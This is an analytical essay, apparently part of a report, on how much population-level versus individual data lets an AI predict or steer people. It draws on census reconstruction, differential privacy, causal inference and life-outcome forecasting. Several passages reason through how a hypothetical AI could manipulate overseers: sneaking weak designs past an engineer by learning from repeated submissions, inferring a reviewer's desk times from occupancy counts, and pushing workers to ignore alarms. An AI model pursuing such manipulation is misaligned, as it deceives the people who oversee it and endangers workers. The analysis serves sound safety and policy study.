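Three years earlier, W. S. Robinson had shown how wrong researchers can be when they infer a pattern among individuals from a pattern among groups, which statisticians call ecological inference. In the 1930 US census, states with larger immigrant populations tended to have less illiteracy (a correlation of −0.53 across 48 states), yet immigrants themselves were slightly more likely than other people to be illiterate (a correlation of +0.12 across individuals). Immigrants had tended to settle in states where most people could read.

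The uncertainty comes from missing tables, so additional tables can reduce it. Suppose the plant has two buildings with equal numbers of workers. In one, 90% of workers are under 40 and 80% wear respirators. In the other, the figures are 50% and 40%. The plantwide rates are the same as before, but the separate figures imply that at least half of the under-40s wear respirators. If one building employed only people under 40, its overall rate of respirator use would also be the exact rate for its younger workers. A system with individual records like those in CHAD doesn't need bounds because it can count the people who have both characteristics.

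### From tables back to records

Dinur and Nissim (2003), in *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy*, studied what someone can learn by asking for many counts. They treated a database as a string of n bits, one per person, and a query as a request for the total over a chosen subset. For example, a 1 could mean that a worker took off a respirator during a shift. If the total is one for Ana and Ben, one for Ben and Carl, and two for Ana and Carl, then Ana and Carl took theirs off and Ben didn't. The three counts together reveal what each person did, even though each count covers two people.

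Small errors in the counts don't prevent reconstruction of the database. Dinur and Nissim proved that an attacker with enough queries can recover nearly all of a database of n workers unless the errors are at least on the order of √n, which is 100 for 10,000 workers. If two candidate databases disagree about 1,000 of those workers, their counts for a randomly chosen subset will typically differ by about 15. If the errors are smaller than that, the attacker can discard the candidate that fits badly, and after enough queries only near copies of the true database remain.

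Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023), in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, carried out such an attack on real tables. The Census Bureau, where several of them worked, had published more than 150 billion statistics from the 2010 census, assuming that tables reveal less than records do. The team used 34 of the 180 sets of tables. Some census blocks took almost no computing to reconstruct. Together, three tables show that a block in Yankton, South Dakota, has a single resident, a non-Hispanic white man aged 25 to 29. For larger blocks, the team used software that searches for whole-number solutions to systems of equations. For one block in Jefferson County, Alabama, only one set of 16 records fits all the tables.

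In *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, Muralidhar (2022) objected to earlier results from this work, arguing that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables, so finding one proves little. Abowd and colleagues responded by calculating the largest share of records that could differ between any two solutions, the Duncan and Davis question on a national scale. When ages are grouped into 38 bands, the share is zero in 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people. Across the whole country it is at most 20.1%. This answers the objection for those 97 million people, but the objection still partly holds elsewhere. The attack also recovers only the bureau's internal file, in which the bureau had already swapped some households between places to protect confidentiality.

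Recovering a record is different from predicting one. In Lincoln County, West Virginia, 96.7% of residents identified as white alone in 2020, so anyone can guess a resident's answer with great confidence, even if that resident never returned the form. Abowd and colleagues don't count such a guess as a leak, so they compared their attack with a guesser who always names the most common race and ethnicity on the block. When both used commercial lists of names, addresses, sexes and birth dates, the guesser was right more often overall (45.9% of attempts, against 41.2%). But 3.4 million people in the perfectly reconstructed blocks had a combination of sex and age that was unique on their block and were not of its most common race and ethnicity. The guesser is wrong about all of them, while the attack was right about 95% of them.

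The census attack needed many tables. Those for inhabited areas contained about 5.0 billion independent statistics, or roughly 16 per resident. Nobody could recover a single respondent's day from one rounded average of time spent indoors by 9,386 people. The Exposure Factors Handbook's table on 38 filmed children is more vulnerable, particularly if other publications describe the same children. From either source, an attacker can recover only what was recorded. The census attack recovered people's sex, age, race and ethnicity, but not their opinions.

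### Limiting the leak

Differential privacy puts a ceiling on what published statistics can reveal about any one person. The method adds random noise, in an amount set by a number ε (epsilon). A procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's record and any set of possible outputs S,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S).

With ε = 0.1, replacing one person's record can change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most 1.105. An attacker who knew everyone else's records and thought it equally likely that Ana had or hadn't removed her respirator could become at most 52.5% sure either way.

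This protection barely reduces accuracy in large surveys. One standard method would add noise averaging about ten person-days to the total time that the 9,386 respondents spent indoors, which would move their 87% average by about a tenth of a percentage point. The same noise would make a count for a block of 16 people useless. The protection also weakens with each release, because the ε values add up. A thousand tables with an ε of 0.1 each have a total ε of 100, which gives a factor of e^100, far too large to protect anyone.

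The Census Bureau used differential privacy in 2020. In June 2026, a government order banned the bureau from using statistical noise to protect privacy, according to *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (Wang, 2026). Bureau officials have since conceded that the ban will make some data impossible to publish, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss*.

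Adding this kind of noise would do little to prevent manipulation. Dwork's *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis* describes the aim as revealing accurate statistics about a group of respondents while preserving each individual's privacy, so a successful method leaves patterns in the population intact. If a large trial found that workers obey a notice more often when it describes a loss, that finding would remain after the noise was added. A system trained on it could word notices effectively for people who were never in the trial, even without information about any participant.

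### One person over time

In 2004 the psychologist Peter Molenaar argued that much of psychology draws conclusions about individuals from differences between people. *When Average Isn't Good Enough* credits him with linking this problem to ergodicity, a concept from physics. A process is ergodic if following one member for a long time gives the same statistics as observing all members at once. Human behavior is ergodic only if everyone follows the same statistical pattern and that pattern stays the same over time. The children's sleep in Wu and colleagues' diaries fails the first requirement, because about a quarter of the variance lay between children and an ergodic process would have none there.

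Sometimes the relationship between two behaviors even reverses. Here are invented records of three workers on two days each:

| Worker | Cooler day | Hotter day | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packer | 18 °C, 3 hours in respirator | 22 °C, 1 hour | 20 °C, 2 hours |
| Welder | 24 °C, 5 hours | 28 °C, 3 hours | 26 °C, 4 hours |
| Foundry worker | 30 °C, 7 hours | 34 °C, 5 hours | 32 °C, 6 hours |

Workers with hotter jobs wear their respirators longer on average, perhaps because hot jobs are also dustier, but each worker wears the respirator less on hotter days. A system designed to reduce respirator use, given only the averages for each worker, would conclude that it should cool the building, which would probably increase use instead.

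Reversals like this occur in real data. *Nonergodicity and Simpson's paradox in neurocognitive dynamics of cognitive control* notes that faster people are often more accurate, but a person who tries to respond faster makes more mistakes. *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* summarizes a study by Fisher and colleagues (2018), who looked for such differences in six samples. The variance was up to four times larger within individuals than within groups. Fear and avoidance were always positively correlated between people, but within people, one subgroup showed no correlation, and a few individuals were more likely to approach a situation when they were afraid of it.

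Similarly, people with mood disorders have higher cortisol on average, but *Single-Subject Research in Psychiatry* describes a study that followed 30 people individually and found that the link between mood and cortisol varied greatly among them. A result for a group applies to its individual members only if the process is ergodic.

Group patterns are still useful for influencing people despite this limit. Most of Fisher and colleagues' participants presumably did avoid what they feared, and a system that sends the same frightening message to a million people can be wrong about some of them and still influence many others. The limit protects only individuals, and only until the system has observed them for long enough. An AI that works with the same operators for a year would collect the repeated observations of each person that a survey of strangers doesn't provide.

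### Seeing and doing

Even a complete record of everyone's behavior would leave out what people would have done in other circumstances. Observational knowledge covers what people do in their actual circumstances, while interventional knowledge covers what they would do if someone changed those circumstances. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for this difference. P(wears respirator | notice) is the rate of respirator use at sites that have a warning notice. P(wears respirator | do(notice)) is what the rate would be after putting up notices regardless of what normally leads a site to have one. In a diagram of causes, the "do" deletes every arrow that leads into the notice, as *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion* (2026) explains.

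Suppose half of all sites have a notice, and 80% of workers wear respirators at those sites and 40% at the others. There are at least two explanations for the difference.

- The notice works. Putting one up everywhere would raise overall use from 60% to 80%, and taking them all down would lower it to 40%.
- Strict managers put up notices and also enforce the rules, while lenient managers do neither, and workers ignore the notice itself. Use would stay at 60% whether notices went up everywhere or came down.

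Both explanations predict the same records for every worker at every site, so collecting more records can't distinguish between them. *Directed Information* (2026) uses a structure like the second explanation, with a common cause and no arrow from one effect to the other, to show that a statistical dependence need not be a causal effect.

Many other explanations also fit. Nobody has observed what workers at the sites with notices would do without one, or what workers at the other sites would do with one. Since each unobserved rate could be anywhere from 0 to 100%, use with notices everywhere could be between 0.5 × 80% = 40% and 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 100% = 90%. Use with no notices anywhere could be between 20% and 70%. The effect of the notice could therefore be anything from a loss of 30 percentage points to a gain of 70, so nobody can tell from the records whether it helps.

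Elias Bareinboim and colleagues proved in 2022 that this is the normal situation. Their causal hierarchy theorem concerns structural causal models, which give an equation for each variable in terms of its causes and some background factors. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) describes three levels of information in such a model, from lowest to highest: observational, interventional and counterfactual. Each level determines the levels below it. But according to *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026), the theorem shows that for almost all models, observational data do not fully determine the answers to interventional and counterfactual questions. "Almost all" means roughly that a model picked at random has zero probability of being an exception.

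Researchers get around the theorem by adding assumptions or by experimenting. If some strict managers had forgotten to put up a notice, and the records showed which managers were strict, an analyst could compare sites with equally strict managers. But the comparison would be sound only if strictness were the only common cause, which the analyst couldn't establish from the records. An experiment needs fewer assumptions. Suppose a researcher picks forty workers, each at a different site, and randomly assigns notices to half of the sites. If the notice causes the whole difference, about 16 of the 20 workers with a notice will wear respirators, compared with 8 of the 20 without. If managers cause it, about 12 in each group will. A researcher who credited the notice only when the gap was larger than four workers would be right about nine times in ten, and no amount of passive observation could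 match that accuracy.

A minute-by-minute record of a million lives is still observational, whereas the two averages from the trial with forty workers are interventional. According to the rule in *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026), answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one. A manipulator needs to know what people would do if they received a certain message, which is an interventional question, so the two averages would be more useful to it than the record.

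The theorem also doesn't rule out good guesses. It covers only what follows from observational data without further assumptions, and an AI trained on engineering texts would have plenty of background knowledge. The AI might reasonably assume that notices do some good and that sites with notices tend to have stricter managers, and a guess based on those assumptions might be close enough to exploit.

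Even a trial may not show how many people a notice persuaded and how many it put off. If 80% of workers wear respirators with a notice and 40% without, the notice could have persuaded 40% of workers and put off nobody, or persuaded 60% and led another 20% to take theirs off. Telling these cases apart requires counterfactual information about what the same worker would have done with and without the notice. A foreman would need that information to explain why one worker took off a respirator, but someone who only wants to raise or lower the number of workers wearing them would not.

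### Preferences and errors

Motives are even harder to recover from behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, assume an observer who knows exactly what a person would do in every situation (the person's policy, π). The observer tries to split this policy into a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which represents how the person turns wants into actions, including all biases and mistakes. A pair fits if p(R) = π.

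Any reward function at all can be part of a pair that fits, because one can always choose a planner that ignores the reward and outputs π. Take a worker who removes a respirator at three o'clock on a hot afternoon. All of these accounts predict it:

- The worker values comfort above healthy lungs and reasons well.
- The worker wants healthy lungs but underestimates the dust.
- The worker wants nothing and simply follows a routine.
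- The worker loves discomfort and always does the opposite of what would bring it about.

The last two are absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simple explanations doesn't exclude them. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given pair of planner and reward. The program for the routine account is hardly longer than the one for the policy itself. A realistic account needs a longer program because it has to specify the size of every bias, such as how much an irrelevant number raises what someone will pay, and why it does so more for chocolate than for wine. Reversing both the planner and the reward adds almost nothing to the program, so a preference and its opposite are about equally simple.

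An assistant that guesses wrong about what a person wants can do a lot of damage. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the assistant does, its loss is at least half the worst possible under some reward function consistent with the person's behavior. People constantly judge each other's motives and often agree, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what counts as reasonable. They call these normative assumptions, and nobody learns them from observation alone.

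The theorem doesn't limit prediction, because it starts from an observer who can already predict everything. The policy includes what people do when somebody misleads or pressures them, so a manipulator who knew the policy could look up the message that produces the desired action. In their appendix on manipulation, Armstrong and Mindermann mention systems that show people manipulative advertisements and then naively and wrongly conclude from the resulting purchases that people really like the products.

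No real dataset comes close to a full policy, though, so motives are still of some practical use. If nobody has ever told the workers how much dust they breathe, their past behavior doesn't show how they would respond to being told. The worker who underestimates the dust would put the respirator back on, but the one who prefers comfort wouldn't. A system that models beliefs and desires could guess at these responses before seeing any, while a system that only has records would have to test the message first.

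### What a system that steers people must contain

The theorems so far concern what a system can learn from given data. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, start from what a system can do and derive what it must have learned. Their setting is an environment with a finite number of states, where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that state s′ follows when the agent takes action a in state s. The agent receives goals built from up to n steps, such as reaching one state and then another, and it may fail at any of them at most a fraction δ more often than the best possible agent would. Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can query such an agent can work out an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P from its choices alone, with an error of at most

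√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.8 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 20 percentage points when n is 10, 6 points when n is 100 and 2 points when n is 1,000.

The proof works by offering an agent bets. For example, suppose an agent can show a worker a notice, after which the worker puts on a respirator with probability 0.8. The agent's goal is for the worker to comply, over ten showings, either at most k times or more than k times, and its first action commits it to one of these outcomes. When k is 7, a competent agent picks "more than seven", which has a 68% chance. When k is 8, it picks "at most eight", which has a 62% chance. This switch at eight out of ten shows that the probability 0.8 is built into the agent's behavior, whether or not its designers gave it a model.

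These probabilities describe the effects of the agent's actions, so if the agent acts on people, the probabilities are interventional knowledge about people. A system can't be good at steering people toward many different, distant ends without knowing how they respond to its actions. This supports the restriction proposals in one respect, since a system that truly lacked this knowledge could not have the general skill, but it also means that developers can't remove the knowledge and keep the skill.

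The theorem does not cover narrow manipulators. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is skilled only at goals it can reach with its next action, its choices cannot be used to recover even rough transition probabilities. For example, if a system always picked the more persuasive of two messages, an observer could learn which one worked better, but not how well either worked. The theorem also requires that the environment's rules never change and that every state can be reached from every other. People can violate both conditions, because those who discover a deception change how they respond and may never trust the system again.

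Richens and colleagues also assumed that the agent observes the entire state of its environment and never acts at random, which rules out cases where the state includes hidden beliefs. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions, provided that δ is below one half, but the goals here still refer to the hidden states. Cifuentes notes that if the goals refer only to what the agent can observe, the agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world. A system whose goals concern only people's visible behavior may therefore not need to represent their beliefs, but this exception does not apply if its goals concern those beliefs.

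An agent's model of people may also leave out which changes cause which. Suppose that workers who read a notice come to understand the danger and put on respirators at the same time. According to Richens and colleagues, an agent can reach every goal in that environment without knowing which of two simultaneous changes causes the other, so it could manage these workers without treating belief as a cause. An earlier paper by Richens and Everitt proved that the agent would need the causal structure to keep performing well when the environment changed. By the definitions used here, associative theory of mind would be enough to steer people in familiar conditions, but steering them as conditions vary would require causal theory of mind.

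The ventilation system is also affected if it runs the building, though not if it only produces designs, because then it never acts on anyone. To keep the air clean for weeks at a time, it has to account for the state of the building, which includes whether the windows are open. People open them when a room gets stuffy and close them when it gets cold, so a system that does this job well must have learned how occupants respond to its choice of airflow and temperature. It would have this small amount of interventional knowledge about people even if the developers had withheld every survey.

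### Obstacles to manipulation and obstacles to explanation

A system trying to get a weak design past a particular engineer would gain little from population data. Rates for engineers in general don't determine what this one does, the pattern across engineers may not hold within a single engineer, and none of the data shows how this engineer would react to a different kind of report. Repeated contact removes all three obstacles, because each design the system submits is an intervention and the engineer's approval or rejection is the result. The system would learn about the engineer from this loop of submission and correction, which Kumar and Garrabrant worried about, even if its training data contained nothing about people.

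The first two obstacles mostly don't apply to crowds. To get workers at hundreds of sites to ignore an alarm, a system only has to know what would make more of them comply, not which workers will comply or how any one of them varies. The causal hierarchy theorem is the only remaining obstacle, and a published trial or a few dozen of the system's own experiments would be enough to overcome it. Developers who want to rely on the theorem's protection would therefore have to withhold trial results and limit the system's chances to experiment on people. Withholding surveys of where people spend their time would add very little.

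The impossibility of separating preferences from errors mainly hinders the people who oversee the system. Under Armstrong and Mindermann's definition, an agent overrides someone's preferences when it puts that person in a situation where their behavior serves those preferences badly, so an overseer who applies the definition has to know what the person wanted. Suppose workers take off their respirators after a system sends them a message. The system can send the message again without determining why they did so. But the overseer can't tell from the workers' behavior alone whether the message informed them of a real fall in dust levels, making their choice sensible, or exploited a weakness in their judgment.

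## How well population data predict individual people

The theorems show that group statistics do not always determine one person's behavior, but they don't show how inaccurate a prediction for that person would usually be. Epidemiologists encountered the problem of predicting individual outcomes from group data decades ago, because doctors want to know which patients will fall ill and population studies mostly show how many will.

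### Risk factors as forecasts

In 1985 the British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose published "Sick individuals and sick populations", which compared two ways to prevent disease. Doctors can find and treat the people at highest risk, or a government can try to lower everyone's risk a little. *Combating Disease Mongering* recounts Rose's argument that the second approach could achieve more, because many people at low risk may produce more cases than a few at high risk. Rose also warned that the second approach gives any one person only a small chance of benefiting.

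Margaret Pepe and colleagues took up a related problem in 2004. According to *Quantification of population benefit in evaluation of biomarkers*, they examined the limits of the odds ratio, a common measure of how strongly a risk factor goes with a disease, as a guide to how well the factor works in screening. If a share t of the people who get the disease have the factor, and a share f of the people who don't get it, the odds ratio is

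OR = [t/(1 − t)] / [f/(1 − f)].

Suppose a factor has an odds ratio of 3 and flags 10% of non-cases. If t is the share of cases it flags, then t/(1 − t) = 3 × 0.1/0.9 = 1/3, so the factor flags only 25% of cases.

Suppose the risk factor is a dusty job, and 100 of 10,000 workers develop a lung disease. Twenty-five of those 100 workers have dusty jobs, as do 990 of the other 9,900. A forecaster who predicted the disease for everyone in a dusty job would be right about 25 of 1,015 people, or 2.5%, and would miss 75 cases. Those 75 cases illustrate Rose's argument, since most of the disease occurs among workers at low risk.

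An engineer can use the same figures without predicting what will happen to any individual worker. If dust causes all of the extra risk, removing it would prevent about 16 of the 25 cases in dusty jobs.

Even much stronger associations predict individual cases poorly. *Interpretation of Genetic Association Studies* calculates the false-positive rate of a single yes-or-no marker that detects 80% of cases of a disease. The marker would wrongly flag 29% of people without the disease at an odds ratio of 10, and still 7% at an odds ratio of 50.

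### Forecasts from thousands of facts

A forecaster with more data than a single risk factor might do better. The Fragile Families Challenge tested this in 2017, with data on more than 4,200 American families interviewed six times since a child's birth. Hundreds of researchers received the data up to age 9 and tried to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades, perseverance and whether the household had suffered material hardship. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reports that all 160 submitted models predicted poorly. According to the results Matthew Salganik and colleagues published in 2020, the best entries only modestly outperformed a regression on four variables that an expert had chosen.

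Those six outcomes might have been unusually hard to predict. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, of life outcomes, therefore tried 484 outcomes from the same survey, using more than 15,000 variables and training up to 15,160 models for each outcome. They scored the forecasts by

R² = 1 − (squared errors of the model) / (squared errors from always guessing the average).

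A perfect forecast scores 1, and guessing the average scores 0. The median score was 0.03, and for 31% of the outcomes the selected model did no better than guessing the average. A regression on one variable nearly matched these elaborate models (median difference 0.01). The best forecasts were mostly of physical traits and slow-changing circumstances, such as height (0.62) and household income (0.53).

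An R² of 0.03 reduces the typical prediction error by only about 1.5%, because √0.97 is roughly 0.985. The average over the 2,121 families in the analysis has a standard error of about 2% of the standard deviation (1/√2,121). The survey therefore gives a very precise average for families like these, but a forecast for one of their children is only slightly more accurate than guessing the average.

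Researchers disagree about why. *Combining the Strengths of Dutch Survey and Register Data* (2024) lists several explanations: scientists may understand child development less well than they thought, lives may be inherently unpredictable, or a few thousand families may be too few for the algorithms. More data of the same kind would help only with the last. The kind of data matters too. Cantrell and colleagues cite a study of births and adoptions in which a small survey gave better forecasts than large government registers, largely because it recorded whether people intended to have children. Developers who want to withhold data about mental states would therefore have good reason to remove a column of stated intentions before many columns of recorded behavior.

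National suicide totals are far easier to predict than individual suicides. About 46,000 people in the United States died by suicide in 2020, according to *Understanding Suicide over the Life Course Using Data Science Tools*, and the national total usually changes by only a few percent from year to year. In 2017 Joseph Franklin and colleagues pooled 365 studies that had followed people over time, covering 16 types of risk factor. They found that any one factor predicted suicide and suicide attempts only marginally better than chance, and that prediction had not improved in 50 years, according to *Suicide risk assessment*.

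*Suicide risk assessment* also points out that no therapist would rely on one or two factors. But models that combine many factors have predicted poorly too. *Passive Sensing in the Prediction of Suicidal Thoughts and Behaviors* cites a systematic review in which, for most models, at most one in a hundred of the people flagged later died by suicide. Much of this is because suicide is rare. In 2020, 12.2 million American adults had serious thoughts of suicide. Even if everyone who died by suicide that year had been among them, flagging them all would have been correct for fewer than four in a thousand.

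Timing makes prediction even harder. People often go from thinking about suicide to acting within days or hours, but the studies reviewed in *Demographics as predictors of suicidal thoughts and behaviors* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2017) followed people for an average of 9.4 years. A person's sex or age hardly changes over days or hours, so these traits help little in predicting when someone will act.

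### Forecasts from a person's own history

Some newer models, which use detailed sequences of events in each person's life, do better. In *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives*, Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2023) trained a model called life2vec on Danish government registers of each resident's income, occupation, industry, working hours, municipality and hospital diagnoses from 2008 through 2015. They turned each record into a short, dated artificial sentence, so that a life became a long text. The model first learned to fill in hidden words, much as language models do, and then to predict who would die within the next four years.

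The life2vec model scored 78.8% at predicting who would die, on a scale where predicting that everyone survives scores 50%. Life tables, which give the averages actuaries use, scored 55.5%. An older type of neural network scored 77.8% using the same records, which suggests that the records contribute much more to the accuracy than the new design does. Deaths among people the model had given a low chance of dying included two from accidents, two from cancer and one from a heart attack.

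Savcisens and colleagues also tested whether the model could predict personality, using 9,794 people's questionnaire responses to four statements about extraversion, such as "On most days, I feel cheerful and optimistic". The model did better than random guessing on the task, and significantly better than the older network on two of the four statements. Jobs, pay and diagnoses therefore contain traces of personality, even though the registers don't record how people feel. However, the model had to learn from other people's questionnaires to find those traces. Developers could remove that source by withholding the questionnaires, although a system trained on a lot of text about salespeople and librarians might still guess some of the links between jobs and personality.

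Health records give more modest results. In *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (2025), Shmatko, Jung and colleagues trained Delphi-2M on the diagnoses, sex, weight category, and smoking and drinking habits of 402,799 volunteers in UK Biobank, a British research project. Given one person's history, the model estimates the rates of more than 1,000 diseases and can generate possible futures. They measured its accuracy by AUC, the chance that the model ranks someone who gets a disease above someone who doesn't, where 0.5 is guessing. The average was 0.76, falling to 0.70 for forecasts ten years ahead and to 0.67 for Danes whose data the model had never seen.

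The model simulated future diagnoses for each of about 63,000 people from age 60 onward, and 17% of its diagnoses for the first year were correct. Predictions based only on age and sex were correct 12% to 13% of the time. Yet the same simulations, added together, closely matched the real rates of disease at ages 70 to 75, because the errors about individuals largely canceled out.

Shmatko and colleagues then trained another copy of the model entirely on invented histories that the first model had generated, and its average AUC was 0.74. This matters for any rule that bans personal records from training, because the second copy learned nearly all the patterns the first model had learned about how diseases follow each other, without ever receiving a real patient's record.

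Developers have since built much larger models of the same kind. *TWICE* (2026) describes one, CoMET, whose training data cover 118 million patients from 310 American health systems. *Curiosity-0826-4B* (2026) introduces its successor, which has 4.3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), compared with 2.2 million in Delphi-2M, and also simulates the health of children. *LifeSentence* (2026) instead adapts a language model to survey histories from only about 65,000 people. The adapted model outperforms traditional models across 18 tasks and accepts requests in ordinary words, such as one to generate all of a person's events until retirement. All of these models predict a person's future from that person's own history.

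### Individual paths from crowd counts

In one case, researchers recovered individuals' behavior without starting from individual records. In *Trajectory Recovery From Ash*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017) reduced two sets of Chinese mobile-phone data to the number of people near each cell tower in every half hour, then tried to work out each person's path from those counts. Unlike the census attack described earlier, which relied on the arithmetic of overlapping tables, this one also relied on three facts about how people behave.

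1. Most people stay put at night, so the method links each person at midnight to the nearest available place in the next half hour.
2. People who are moving tend to keep moving the same way. Someone who was at kilometer 2 and is now at kilometer 3 will probably be near kilometer 4 next.
3. People repeat their days, so the method joins Monday's path to whichever Tuesday path visits the most similar places.

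For the third step, Xu and colleagues used entropy, a measure of how spread out someone's time is. If H(U) is the entropy of one day's path and H(V) that of the next, the mismatch between them is

G = H(U + V) − [H(U) + H(V)]/2.

If someone splits each day equally between home and the same office, the entropy is 1 bit for each day and 1 bit for the two days combined, so G is 0. If they instead split the second day equally between two places they didn't visit on the first, the combined entropy is 2 bits and G is 1. The method picks the links that give the smallest total mismatch across everyone.

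Xu and colleagues recovered 91% of the half-hourly locations of 15,500 app users and 73% of those of 100,000 phone customers. The two most visited places were enough to tell over 95% of the recovered paths apart, so anyone who knew where a person lived and worked could often find that person's path. Using larger areas raised accuracy for the phone customers to 89% but made their paths less distinctive.

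These figures are probably near the upper end of what such an attack can do. In a separate test, accuracy fell from 99% with 1,000 people to about 50% with 100,000, which is hard to reconcile with the 73%. In *Demystifying Trajectory Recovery From Ash*, D'Silva, Shahi and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the method and tested it on public data from Beijing and from taxis in Porto. It recovered at most 41% of locations, or 54% after they improved it. They had fewer than 200 people in each dataset and had to fill many gaps in the data, so their tests may understate the risk, but they concluded that the original figures were exaggerated. The method also requires every count to cover exactly the same people.

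A city's published statistics rarely meet that condition. A ventilation system that counts the people in each room of an office every few minutes comes closer, because mostly the same staff arrive every day. These counts are aggregate statistics by definition, and an engineer would have good reason to supply them, but they could reveal when a particular reviewer is usually at their desk.

### Simulations from demographics and from interviews

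Opinions and choices are closer than locations to what a manipulator would want to predict. Several teams have asked language models to answer questions as a particular person would, varying how much information about that person they gave the model. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, recruited 1,052 American adults, had an AI interview each of them for about two hours, and gave them surveys, personality tests and games with real money. The participants repeated the tests two weeks later, which showed how consistently they answered.

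Park and colleagues have since revised the study with Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model. On 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey, they found the following accuracy:

| Information about the participant | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| None: always choose the sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
| Demographic details | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
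| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The participant's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Using demographics was about one point more accurate than always choosing the most common answer. Using the interview and survey answers together was more than 13 points more accurate, out of a possible gain of 20 or so. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) recounts that the original version of the study became known for finding that simulations from interviews were 85% as accurate as people's own repeated answers. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because by the same measure, and with the revised figures, always choosing the most common answer would be 75% as accurate (59.3/79.5) without any knowledge of the person.

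The interviews contained the answer to about one question in ten and enough information to infer the answers to about four in ten more. A student who mentions full-time classes, for instance, probably has no supervisor at work. When Park and colleagues randomly deleted 80% of each interview, accuracy fell by only about two points. But the interviews didn't help predict what people did with money in the games. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 with demographics, 0.29 with interviews and surveys, and 0.28 from guessing the average choice. The simulated players kept choosing more like earnings maximizers than the real players did.

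Studies of digital twins, which simulate particular people from long records of their survey answers, are less encouraging. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports that twins with a full record answered more like twins with only demographics than like the real people. According to the summary in *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), accuracy across 164 outcomes was 74.8% with the full record, 74.6% with demographics and 73.4% with no information about the person. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) removes each question's average answer before scoring. In its main comparison, demographics explained only 2.2% of the remaining variation and the fullest record only 4.4%.

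The results probably differ because the teams asked the models to predict different things. Park and colleagues suggest that surveys predict attitudes well because surveys record attitudes. Similarly, in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026), the twins' scores on five traits correlated with people's own scores at 0.20 to 0.45 when the twins had only demographics, and at 0.49 to 0.83 once they had all the other data on those people. A long record seems to help most when it contains information close to what the model is predicting.

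Simulating groups requires much less data about individuals. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia and Sharma, 2026) found that simulated respondents came closer to the overall spread of human answers but still predicted individuals poorly. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a system that used no interviews or individual training records. It correctly predicted the direction of differences between groups 84% of the time. On questions held back from its training, an average of about 4.5% of respondents would have had to change their answers to match its forecast exactly, compared with 5.6% for a forecast that gave every group the national figure.

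### Where the individual accuracy came from

Judging what these results mean for a ban on individual records requires separating the data a model had about the person from what it learned from data about everyone else.

| Forecast | Data on the person predicted | Data on other people | Mental states in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes at 15 (Cantrell and colleagues) | Surveys from birth to age 9 | The same surveys | Some |
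| Survival (Savcisens and colleagues) | Income, work and diagnoses | The same registers | Not directly |
| Personality (Savcisens and colleagues) | Income, work and diagnoses | Registers and questionnaires | Only other people's answers |
| Disease (Shmatko and colleagues) | Diagnoses, sex, weight, smoking and drinking | The same records | Not directly |
| Location (Xu and colleagues) | None separately | Counts that include the person | No |
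| Opinions from demographics (Park and colleagues) | A few attributes | The language model's training text | Political leaning |
| Opinions from interviews (Park and colleagues) | Two hours of talk | The same training text | Many |

Apart from the location counts, every forecast that clearly beat the average used microdata about the person being predicted. Life tables and demographic simulations both show that group membership alone added little. A domain-restricted AI that had only the Exposure Factors Handbook would therefore predict any particular operator poorly. The operator's own records would probably help more, though the survey of American families shows that individual records don't guarantee accuracy.

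The location counts, like the census tables, are aggregates in form, but they contain so many separate figures that they approach microdata. A rule allowing population data would therefore have to take into account how finely the figures divide time, place and people.

### Forecasting an outcome and changing it

An accurate forecast doesn't show how to change the outcome. Shmatko and colleagues caution against treating the patterns in Delphi-2M as causes that could be acted on to change a person's health. Some of the patterns come from record-keeping. The model predicts eight times the rate of blood poisoning for people who already have other hospital records, partly because hospitals make most of those diagnoses and UK Biobank lacks hospital data for some participants. Deleting someone's hospital records would lower their predicted risk without changing their health.

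Newer health models generally share this limitation. *Medical world models in healthcare* (2026) notes that models such as Delphi-2M and CoMET can generate plausible futures but generally don't represent how an intervention would change a patient's condition. *Understanding Suicide over the Life Course Using Data Science Tools* describes the same problem for groups, whose suicide rates differ in well-known ways while the factors that anyone could change remain unclear.

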